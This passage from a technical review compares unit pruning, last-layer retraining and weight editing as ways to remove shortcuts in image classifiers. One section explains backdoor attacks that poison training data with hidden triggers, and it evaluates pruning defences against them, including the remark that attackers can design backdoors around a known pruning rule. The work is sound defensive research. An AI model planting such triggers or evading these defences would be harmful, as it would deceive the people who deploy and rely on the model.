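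This experiment tests pruning combined with refitting the last layer, rather than pruning alone. Refitting adjusts the bias and the remaining weights, which avoids a collapse like the one in the two-unit example at the start. Since the images were still biased, refitting gave the classifier no reason to ignore the backgrounds, so the improvement over the other sets must come from the choice of units. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if Rott Shaham and colleagues had set the rejected units to zero without refitting. They also report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether every breed benefited.

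MAIA's criterion is also stricter than the usual meaning of "spurious". It rejects a unit that responds to two breeds, even if the unit detects something relevant such as short legs, and it rejects units when in doubt, so the 28 rejected units may not all have carried background information. MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from a single generated image, and its image editor sometimes failed to make the requested change. In a separate test, a better image generator improved MAIA's descriptions of units, so its tools partly limited its performance.

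A simpler method, using an L1 penalty and 320 balanced images, selected 22 units that reached 86.5% accuracy, 2.8 points above MAIA's. MAIA is therefore most useful when balanced images are unavailable, although someone still has to tell it which features are legitimate.

### From planted marks to natural shortcuts

These experiments show that removing units can weaken a planted shortcut, but natural shortcuts may be stored differently. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared the two kinds by training networks on CIFAR-10 with a digit planted in the corner, on Waterbirds, and on CelebA. For each dataset they made a clean version, in which the shortcut didn't predict the label, and a biased version, in which it nearly always did.

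To find where a network picks up the shortcut, researchers divided it into six consecutive blocks of layers. They trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on biased data, then measured how much of the extra error caused by the shortcut disappeared. When the first four blocks of a ResNet-18 were trained on clean data, 85% of the extra error disappeared for the planted digit, 65% for the Waterbirds backgrounds, and 30% for gender in CelebA. The network thus picked up the digit mostly in earlier layers and gender mostly in the last convolutional block, so a layer that works well for removing a planted mark may be the wrong one for a natural shortcut.

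Even the planted digit wasn't confined to one block, since clean training of any single block removed at most 66% of the extra error in the ResNet-18. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured whole blocks, so their results don't show how many units within a block carry the shortcut. That number could also differ between planted and natural features.

The datasets were more alike in how much core information survived. Training only the last linear layer of the ResNet-18 on clean data removed between 67% and 80% of the extra error on all three. Most of the core features were therefore still available in the penultimate layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for natural backgrounds. This is encouraging for pruning, but a new linear layer can combine units in ways that pruning can't.

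The experimenter also decides how strong a planted shortcut is. In the same ResNet-18, a faint digit that matched the class on about 15 of every 16 images added 3.1 points of error, while a bold digit that matched on about 127 of every 128 added 21.0 points. Pruning that works on a faint digit may fail on a bold one, so a single planted shortcut can't establish how many units generally need to be pruned.

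Planted marks aren't always easier to find than natural ones. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tests methods that find shortcuts by looking for units that behave differently from the rest. In a network trained on skin images, the units that responded to rulers, which occur naturally in the photographs, stood out clearly. A timestamp planted in images of the digestive tract didn't produce as clear a group of outliers. The timestamp was a dominant feature, and when many units respond to a mark, they no longer look unusual.

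## Backdoor removal by pruning and how far it carries over

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a feature by altering part of the training data so that a particular mark, the trigger, makes the network predict a label the attacker chose. The network still classifies ordinary images correctly, so its user notices nothing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as deliberately added spurious correlations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls the line between a trigger and a natural feature "largely artificial" without further assumptions. If that is right, pruning methods that remove backdoors might also remove natural shortcuts.

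These methods assume that the defender has the trained network and perhaps a few hundred clean images, but doesn't know the trigger. Researchers judge the methods by clean accuracy (accuracy on images without the trigger) and attack success rate (usually the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label).

### Cutting dormant units

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that triggers tend to activate units that output almost nothing on clean images. The method runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. It then prunes units in order, starting with the lowest average, until validation accuracy falls below a set limit. Finally, it fine-tunes the network by training it a little longer on clean images.

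The tests used backdoored networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. With accuracy allowed to fall by at most 4 percentage points, pruning alone reduced attack success to 0%, 13% and 35%, respectively. The procedure first removes the many units that output little on any input, with or without the trigger, which has no effect on the backdoor. It then removes the units that respond only to the trigger, and after them the units needed to classify clean inputs. So although the backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone, they didn't necessarily occupy most of the layer.

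Fine-tuning without pruning left the attack success rate at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs. A unit that outputs zero on every clean image has a gradient of zero, so training on clean images doesn't change its weights. Pruning removes such units, and fine-tuning then adjusts the rest. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows the pruning rule can design a backdoor around it.

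### Cutting sensitive units

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for units that greatly increase a network's error when their weights change slightly. They multiply each unit's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε, and choose the values that most increase the error on clean images. Under these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network did and mostly predicted the attacker's label, even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor units that are normally dormant but that a small change can switch on.

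Their method learns a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 for each unit, by minimising

α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and the maximum is over all allowed δ and ξ. The term with α favors accuracy on clean images. The second term favors accuracy under the worst small change, which pushes down the mask values of units that are easy to switch on. Wu and Wang then cut every unit with a mask value below 0.2, keep its bias, and do no fine-tuning. When they dropped the second term, no mask value came close to zero, so optimizing for accuracy on clean images alone did little to single out units for removal.

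How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, pruning two units in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 units in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and accuracy at 92.48%.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measure sensitivity from the weights alone, without any images. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. A unit that reacts strongly to a small trigger should have a high one. For unit k in layer l, the constant is at most

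‖wₖ‖ × σ(W⁽¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where wₖ is the unit's own weights and σ(W) is the most that a layer can stretch any input. The factors for earlier layers are the same for every unit in the layer, so only the unit's own factor, σₖ, affects its rank. The method cuts a unit if

σₖ > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σₖ across the layer. Zheng, Tang and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and to 5 for Tiny ImageNet. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie that far above the mean, so the rule can never cut more than 10% of a layer in the first case or 3.8% in the second.

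As a check, they added a trigger to test images and measured how much each unit's activation changed. This form of activation contrast isolates the trigger's effect particularly well because the images are otherwise identical. Most units with extreme changes also had unusually high Lipschitz bounds.

### Unlearning and relearning

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first adjust all the network's weights to increase its error on about 500 clean images, stopping when accuracy is close to chance. This mostly erases the features the network uses to classify clean images but leaves the backdoor in place, so the network tends to give every image the attacker's label.

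Li and colleagues then freeze the damaged weights and learn a mask with one value per filter, this time to reduce the error on the same images. They treat filters whose values fall close to zero as likely to carry the backdoor, and cut them from the original, undamaged network. This probably works because the damaged network can regain accuracy quickly by suppressing the filters that keep producing the attacker's label. Both unlearning and relearning are necessary, since relearning alone didn't reduce attack success and unlearning alone destroyed clean accuracy.

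The table gives each paper's results for its own method. All results except Fine-Pruning's are averages over attacks. The shares for reconstructive pruning are based on Wu and Wang's count of 4,810 units in a ResNet-18.

| Method and test | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Units cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, faces | 97.8%, 97.8% | 100%, 0% | Most of one layer |
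| Fine-Pruning, speech | 99.0%, 98.8% | 77.0%, 2.0% | Most of one layer |
| Fine-Pruning, traffic signs | 84.9%, 87.3% | 99.1%, 28.8% | Most of one layer |
| Adversarial pruning, CIFAR-10 | 94.0%, 92.5% | 97.6%, 1.2% | 4.8% (one attack) |
| Lipschitz pruning, CIFAR-10 | 94.0%, 93.4% | 98.7%, 2.8% | At most 10% of any layer |
| Lipschitz pruning, Tiny ImageNet | 63.4%, 62.4% | 97.5%, 1.9% | At most 3.8% of any layer |
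| Reconstructive pruning, CIFAR-10 | 93.5%, 92.2% | 96.3%, 5.0% | 0.6% to 3.2% |

The number of units cut depends on the settings as well as on the backdoor. Wu and Wang cut 233 units against an attack called Blend. Li and colleagues ran the same method against Blend on the same architecture and cut 42. The attack success rate after pruning was about 0.5% in both cases.

Units that serve both the trigger and the ordinary task can also make backdoors harder to remove. In one of Li and colleagues' 12 attacks, the trigger's features overlap with clean ones. Adversarial pruning cut 199 units, the most it cut for any attack, but the attack still succeeded 74.75% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 94.67% to 81.97%. Fine-Pruning left attack success at 98.45%. Reconstructive pruning reduced it to 1.80% with a clean accuracy of 90.93%, so the backdoor could be pruned despite the overlap, but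 two of the rules for finding it failed.

### How the defences stand now

Each research group found that its own method worked best on average. After adversarial pruning, the average attack success rate was 1.2% in Wu and Wang's tests, 14.3% in Li and colleagues' tests, and 18.2% in Zheng, Tang and colleagues' tests. The groups tested different sets of attacks, which probably explains much of the gap.

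Broader comparisons are less favourable. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark whose code includes all four methods, tested 16 defences against 12 attacks. Most of the defences weakened the backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy, but they did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are both small and easy, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. In their own experiments, nearly every defence failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or ruining clean accuracy. They did not run any of the four pruning methods, so their results are a reason for caution about pruning but not direct evidence against it.

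Text models show a similar gap. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), several pruning methods kept clean accuracy at about 91% to 93%, but 28% to 36% of attacks still succeeded.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) checked how backdoor repair affects individual classes. They repaired backdoored networks with several methods, kept only results with an attack success rate of at most 10%, and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. BadNet uses a fixed pattern as its trigger, WaNet uses a slight warping of the image, and Input-Aware uses a trigger that varies from image to image.

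| Attack | Repair | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Largest loss in one class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Fine-tuning only | −0.58 | 13.67 |
| BadNet | Fine-Pruning | −0.55 | 16.00 |
| BadNet | Adversarial pruning | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| WaNet | Fine-tuning only | +1.98 | 9.00 |
| WaNet | Fine-Pruning | −1.14 | 15.67 |
| WaNet | Adversarial pruning | +2.20 | 16.67 |
| Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | +5.17 | 9.67 |
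| Input-Aware | Adversarial pruning | +0.22 | 11.33 |

The 52-point loss is a class collapse like those in the ablation experiments, but it accounts for only 0.52 points of the drop in overall accuracy. The smaller losses are weaker evidence against pruning because each class has only 100 test images, and fine-tuning without pruning lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by 13.67 points under the same attack.

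The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target in all three repetitions. Units that raise the target's score when the trigger appears probably also help to recognise real members of that class. Pruning units that respond to a natural shortcut carries the same risk, because they also raise the score of a particular class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-hit class, so checking only the target isn't enough.

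### Triggers compared with natural shortcuts

Fine-Pruning works because clean images don't contain the trigger, but many ordinary images do contain natural shortcuts. In the two-unit bird classifier from the start, the unit for webbed feet has a lower average activation than the unit for water (about 0.3 against 0.8), so pruning the less active unit first would remove the webbed-feet unit and keep the water unit. Low activation could identify a shortcut unit only if the user's images lacked the shortcut, which is the situation preemptive pruning is designed for.

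Some backdoors resemble natural shortcuts more closely than others because every altered training example keeps its correct label. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning on such a backdoor and found that it barely helped, because the units that carried the trigger also helped classify normal inputs. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024), pruning left attack success largely unchanged in three of four networks, probably because the attack also used important units.

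The Lipschitz rule relies on the trigger being small, though not on dormancy. A few pixels can outweigh the rest of the image only through units that respond unusually strongly. A water background fills much of the picture and can raise the score through many units of ordinary sensitivity, which the rule would miss. The rule might work better on a colour patch or a watermark. But *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found weaknesses that resemble backdoors in networks trained on clean data, so the most sensitive units in an ordinary classifier may be unrelated to the shortcut its user is worried about.

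Adversarial and reconstructive pruning have a different problem, since both learn their masks by reducing the error on clean images. If those images pair the shortcut with its usual label, the units that respond to it help reduce the error, so training favors keeping them. In reconstructive pruning, the unlearning step would erase both the shortcut and the core features, and the relearning step would restore both. Balanced images would avoid this, but they would also make it possible to retrain the last layer instead.

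Pruning may also work less well on features that cover the whole image. When Li and colleagues increased the number of clean images from 500 to 5,000, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks with complex, image-wide triggers. They suspect that the method had begun to prune units needed for clean images. A natural background also spreads across the image, so more data might lower accuracy there too.

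Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy more than removing a trigger should. A trigger carries no information about what the image shows, so removing it perfectly should not lower clean accuracy, and a drop is a sensible signal to stop pruning. A background can be informative, because seabirds are more common near water. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier lost 3.9 points of average accuracy in its repair, almost the entire 4-point drop allowed in Fine-Pruning, so a user who followed the same stopping rule could easily stop before the shortcut was gone.

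Pruning is also less likely to misclassify clean images when the target is a trigger. A unit that outputs zero on clean images adds nothing to their class scores, so removing it leaves those scores unchanged. A shortcut unit does contribute to these scores, and removing it can push a whole class over the decision boundary, as in the two-unit example. The small losses of clean accuracy in backdoor experiments therefore don't reliably predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose if a natural shortcut were pruned.

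Success is easier to measure for a backdoor than for a shortcut, but only if the trigger is known. Researchers who planted the trigger can add it to any test image and count how often the attack still works. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger and so, as Liu and colleagues point out, can't tell when enough units have been removed. Song and colleagues used attack success to choose among repaired networks, which gave the methods help they wouldn't have in practice. Someone repairing a known shortcut can at least test for it if they have labelled images from every group.

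A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the network classifies triggered images correctly. *BackdoorBench* therefore reports robust accuracy as well, which is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. Some images received neither the true label nor the attacker's, and this share tended to be larger on datasets with more classes. Robust accuracy is closer to worst-group accuracy than attack success rate is, because both require the correct label, such as "waterbird" for a waterbird on land. A suppressed backdoor may also still be present. Song and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which backdoors that seemed harmless after repair could become active again.

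Of the four methods, the Lipschitz rule needs no images and the other three need only clean ones. Because none needs triggered images, they would be attractive for shortcuts that nobody has labelled, but nobody appears to have tried any of them on a natural shortcut. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) proposes this use of backdoor defences as future work. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) instead uses ideas about spurious correlations to defend against backdoors.

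*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) comes closest to testing backdoor pruning on a natural shortcut. It used naturally occurring objects as triggers and tested four methods for detecting backdoors, none of which prunes units. One method identified the attacker's label in 16% of the networks, and the other three found on average between 4% and 65% of the altered images. Of the pruning methods, the Lipschitz rule would take the least compute to test on a natural shortcut. It took Zheng, Tang and colleagues 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor, and anyone with a trained Waterbirds classifier could compare the classifier's worst-group accuracy before and after pruning.

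## Cutting units in classifiers trained on shortcut benchmarks

The most direct test of pruning is to cut the units that respond to a known shortcut and measure accuracy in every group. Le and colleagues ran this test on ISIC, where the shortcut is the colour patch beside benign lesions. Cutting the units helped only slightly. Retraining the last layer helped far more, even though the retrained layer still used many units that respond to patches.

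### Cutting the patch units

Le and colleagues started with the ResNet-18 described earlier, whose worst group is malignant lesions with a pasted patch. They cut every penultimate-layer unit with a spurious score above 0.7. This score is the share of the unit's highlighted region that lies on the patch. They also combined the cut with fine-tuning the last layer on images with all groups equally common.

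| Classifier | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Patch units cut | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Patch units cut, then fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

On its own, cutting the patch units raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points, or about 25 of 821 lesions, and accuracy did not collapse in either class. But the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch only narrowed from 20 points to 19, and it should have narrowed more if the cut had removed the patch's influence. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both malignant groups and fell for benign lesions without a patch, so the cut seems mainly to have shifted the decision boundary toward predicting "malignant". Patch units tend to raise the "benign" score, and if they also respond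 weakly to other things, removing them makes all lesions look slightly more malignant.

Fine-tuning can correct a shift like this, so the last two rows are a better test. In those rows, cutting the units narrowed the gap from 24 points to 21. The units evidently carried some of the patch's influence, but most of it remained, though some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar look of pasted patches. Le and colleagues report no comparison with cutting the same number of other units, so the gain may not be specific to patch units.

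The number of units that scored above 0.7 is not reported. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, so only units near the top of the range passed the threshold. The score can also miss relevant units. One unit seemed to respond to the edge of the patch, but its highlighted region barely overlapped the patch, so it scored low. A lower threshold would remove more of the patch's influence, but it would also remove units that sometimes respond to the lesion.

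### What reweighting does differently

DFR keeps the units and replaces the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues run a balanced set of held-out images through the trained network, record the penultimate activations, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from them. Refitting can shrink a weight, enlarge it or change its sign, and can also adjust the bias, whereas pruning can only set weights to zero. Fitting the regression on the training images worked significantly worse, probably because the network had already learned to classify many of the images that don't follow the spurious correlation.

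Le and colleagues applied DFR to the ResNet-18 and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into tiles and let every tile draw information from every other.

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Last-layer weights set to zero | Average spurious score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37%, 71% | 80% | 0.40, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46%, 82% | 52% | 0.45, 0.42 |
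| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16%, 76% | 89% | 0.23, 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66%, 86% | 37% | 0.14, 0.14 |

On Waterbirds, DFR restored nearly all the worst-group accuracy that the ResNet-18 had lost by training on unbalanced backgrounds. When Le and colleagues trained the same architecture on equally many images with balanced backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 83%, only one point higher than with DFR.

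On ISIC, DFR reached 71% and fine-tuning the last layer reached 51%, although both used balanced images. DFR fits a new last layer and tunes the regression's settings for group accuracy on another balanced set, which may explain the difference. The choice of retraining method mattered much more than cutting units did.

DFR set 80% of the weights to zero, but it discarded units about equally often whether or not they focused on the patch, and the average spurious score of the units it kept barely changed. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR works by changing how the remaining units combine rather than by discarding patch units. Two patch units can cancel each other, as in the earlier example with weights of 1 and −1, and cutting one of them would bring the shortcut back.

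The average counts every remaining unit equally, whatever its weight, so it would look the same even if DFR could have kept many patch units with weights too small to matter. The figures rule out the idea that DFR simply deletes patch units, but they don't show how much the remaining ones contribute.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reweighting is fairly simple on Waterbirds because the class scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and for its bird alone. This fits the linear description given earlier, so new weights can set the background's term to zero and keep the bird's, provided the two features point in different directions.

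*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows the difference between cutting and retraining in a classifier whose units are named concepts, so anyone can see which ones describe the background. Retraining a linear version on bird concepts alone raised accuracy by about 13 points in each of the two worst groups on Waterbirds. Removing the background weights without retraining left the model with no useful signal, because it had relied almost completely on the background.

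### Limits of the penultimate layer

Cutting or reweighting units cannot recover core information that the penultimate layer lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, on top of a second picture that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the second picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less when it showed a car or truck, which are harder to recognise. When 1% or 5% of the training images broke the pairing, the penultimate layer held nearly all the core information in all three cases.

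Pretraining probably matters too. The networks in the table above started from ImageNet weights. When Chew and Wang trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR raised its minority-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%.

Earlier layers might also contain useful features that are lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, collected the features from every layer of a ResNet-50, used balanced images to select a small share of them, and fitted a new classifier to those. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than DFR's on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). The gain on skin lesions is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so earlier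 layers seem to add little to what DFR already uses.

### What the gains cost other groups

On ISIC, DFR raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on malignant lesions but lowered its average accuracy from 85% to 79%. Malignant lesions make up only 22% of the test images, so accuracy on benign lesions must have fallen from about 95% to roughly 81% or less.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report all the groups for a ResNet-50.

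| Group | Original | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

On Waterbirds, the minority groups gained up to 20 points and the majority groups lost at most 4. On ISIC, the false alarm rate for benign lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. A clinic might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, but it couldn't see that tradeoff from worst-group accuracy alone.

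The skin-lesion figures also make it unclear what DFR repaired. Before retraining, pasted patches did not lower this network's accuracy on malignant lesions (65.0% against 64.4%), so the gain there can't come from removing the patch's influence. A more likely cause is that half of the balanced images are malignant, compared with 12% of the training images, which biases the new layer toward classifying any lesion as malignant. Lowering the threshold for "malignant" might have achieved part of the gain without retraining.

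After DFR, a patch even made malignant lesions easier to recognise. The patches in malignant images were all pasted in, whereas those beside benign lesions were part of the original photograph. The new layer may have learned to treat signs of pasting as evidence of cancer. If so, retraining on the balanced data replaced one shortcut with another that is also present in the test images.

Le and colleagues also examined individual units of this ResNet-50. Some responded only to the patch or to other irrelevant regions, and DFR had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. Mixed units responded to the centre of the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed units. Cutting one would remove its response to the patch, but also its response to the lesion, which helps classify lesions without a patch.

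### Testing whether features line up with units

Pruning works best if the shortcut lies along the axes of individual units. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They used three pretrained networks without further training: ResNet-50, RegNetY (a larger convolutional network), and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels).

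They used integrated gradients, which estimate each pixel's contribution to a unit by adding up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. A unit's score on an image is

(average |contribution| over bird pixels) − (average |contribution| over background pixels)

and its final score is the average over the training images. A high score means that the unit depends more on the bird. Because the formula averages over pixels, a large background doesn't dominate it as it does the spurious score of Le and colleagues. Like the activation contrast, though, the score depends on the scale of a unit's activation.

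Darbinyan and colleagues kept the units with the highest scores and trained a new linear classifier on them, using the ordinary biased training images. With ResNet-50, keeping 50 of the 2,048 units was significantly better than keeping all of them. This advantage lasted up to about 260 units, so the selection helped only when it removed at least 87% of the layer, which is far more than a few background units. The new classifier also adjusted its weights to the remaining units, so the experiment doesn't show how cutting the same units would affect an already trained classifier.

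To test whether individual units matter, Darbinyan and colleagues applied a random rotation R to the activations. A rotation preserves lengths and angles and loses no information, since any linear classifier w on the original activations z has an exact counterpart Rw on the rotated ones, with (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z. Only the axes change, and each new axis is a mixture of all the original units. Measured by the effective number of units defined earlier, a random rotation spreads any direction in a layer of n units over about n/3 axes. A shortcut concentrated in 20 of 2,048 units would then be spread over about 680 axes.

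The researchers then scored the rotated axes in the same way, kept the best ones and trained a classifier on them. Selecting rotated axes should work worse than selecting original units if bird and background features line up with those units, but should make little difference if the features are spread across many units. The table gives worst-group accuracy and, in brackets, the number of units or axes kept.

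| Network | All units | Selected units | Selected rotated axes | Learned transformation | Balanced training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% (100) | 55.8% (300) | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% (350) | 85.6% (350) | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 79.8% (100) | 76.6% (100) | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% (700) | 89.2% (700) | 93.5% | 94.6% |

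In ResNet-50, selecting original units helped but selecting rotated axes didn't, so its units separate bird from background to some extent. The rotated result also shows that having fewer inputs isn't enough to improve the classifier. Selecting original units closed only a third of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced images. The evidence that units separate bird from background is weaker for RegNetY, where selecting rotated axes gave about half of the total gain.

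Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear map that divides the activations into three parts, from which simple readouts predict the bird, predict the background, and reconstruct the original activations. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a classifier trained on the bird part alone did much better than one trained on selected units. Directions in activation space therefore largely separated the bird from the background, even where individual units didn't. However, the comparison favours the linear map, because the map needs a group label for every training image.

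*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally and independently, without taking the groups into account or removing any units. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over a linear classifier without preprocessing. Some of the apparent benefit of removing background units could therefore come from changing how the linear classifier learns.

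### Why transformers are harder to prune

Selecting units didn't help with DINOv2. Keeping 100 units lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 9 points, and keeping 700 made no difference. Its units' scores also varied less than ResNet-50's, so few stood out as bird or background units.

Le and colleagues found no clear set of patch units in ViT-B/16 either. Average spurious scores were low (0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds), and the highest plotted scores were about 0.4, below the 0.7 cut-off they used for ResNet-18. They suggest that transformer units use information from the whole image and so mix core and spurious features.

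This can't fully explain the Waterbirds figure. The background fills most of each picture, so a heatmap spread over the whole image should score high, not 0.14. A heatmap that highlights nothing scores zero, and many empty heatmaps may have pulled the average down. The low scores alone are weak evidence about where a transformer stores the background. The DINOv2 results are more convincing because they use a different score and include a test of classification accuracy.

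DFR still worked well on ViT-B/16, raising worst-group accuracy on ISIC by 60 points. The core features were available in the penultimate layer, but in combinations of units that removing units can't isolate.

### Units that store exceptions

You et al. report that a few "critical neurons" strongly affect minority groups, which seems like the concentrated shortcut that pruning requires. Zeroing up to three of these channels in a ResNet-50 changed training accuracy on Waterbirds far more for minority groups than for majority groups.

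In nearly all of You and colleagues' experiments, changing the critical channels lowered training accuracy on the minority groups, so these channels were helping the network classify those groups correctly. Cutting a channel that carried the water shortcut should instead raise accuracy on landbirds on water, because the background would no longer count towards "waterbird". Zeroing the water unit in the two-unit example at the start has this effect.

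The three channels with the largest weights seem to have helped mainly with particular training images, so they probably hold memorised exceptions rather than the shortcut. When You and colleagues zeroed them, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.72 points in training but by only 0.31 points in testing. A channel that recognised waterbirds in general should affect both. Someone who looks for "spurious neurons" by measuring which units most affect minority groups could therefore cut the wrong ones.

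However, the evidence for memorisation comes from few images. The training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so 10.72 points corresponds to six images. For landbirds on water, zeroing the same three channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.17 points versus 1.63), which doesn't fit the memorisation explanation.

The contrast between groups is also less striking when counted in images. The largest change in a minority group, 11.96 points, is 22 of 184 landbirds on water. The largest change in a majority group, 2.15 points, is at least as many images, because those groups are much larger. Minority images may simply lie closer to the boundary between classes, since even in training the network correctly classified only 48% of landbirds on water, against 97% of those on land. Almost any disturbance would then change the classification of a larger share of them.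 Cutting random channels would test this, but You and colleagues report no such control.

They also used the critical channels in training. At the start of each round they copied the network without those channels, then trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, although the result depended heavily on the settings. The final network keeps all its channels, so the result is better evidence for discouraging memorisation during training than for pruning a finished classifier.

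### Editing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) got large improvements by changing one last-layer weight per class. They first copied the network and trained a new last layer on the copy to recognise the spurious feature, such as water or land. They then used activations and gradients to rank the new layer's weights by how strongly and exclusively each one supported that feature, and changed the corresponding weight in the original network.

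The new value comes from geometry. The weights w and bias b of a class define a boundary, and replacing the chosen weight wⱼ with

f(wⱼ) = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

turns that boundary at right angles to its old position. Since this is usually too drastic, Hakemi and colleagues go only part of the way and use r·f(wⱼ) + (1 − r)·wⱼ, with r between 0 and 1.

This isn't pruning, although it includes pruning as a special case. Suppose wⱼ is 0.5 and the squares of the other weights add up to 1. Then f(wⱼ) is −4. An r of 0.11 gives a weight of zero, which is the same as cutting the connection, and any larger r makes the unit count against the class it used to support. In general the weight reaches zero at

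r = wⱼ² / (‖w‖² + 1)

which is tiny when the layer has 2,048 units and no weight is unusually large. Hakemi and colleagues settled on an r of 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA, so they almost certainly reversed the weight instead of removing it. The edited unit then offsets the influence of all the other units that still carry the shortcut.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy after the edit |
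|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3%, 93.2% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | 48.8%, 84.9% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1%, 78.3% | 78.4% |

MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the furniture and objects around the animals differ between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the edit did as well as DFR. This result doesn't show that the shortcut is stored in one unit, because one weight can be enough to cancel a shortcut that hundreds of units carry. The result agrees with the earlier calculation, in which cutting one unit cancelled a feature's influence while most of the feature remained in the layer. An edit that is too strong reverses the shortcut's influence, and a different group then has the lowest accuracy.

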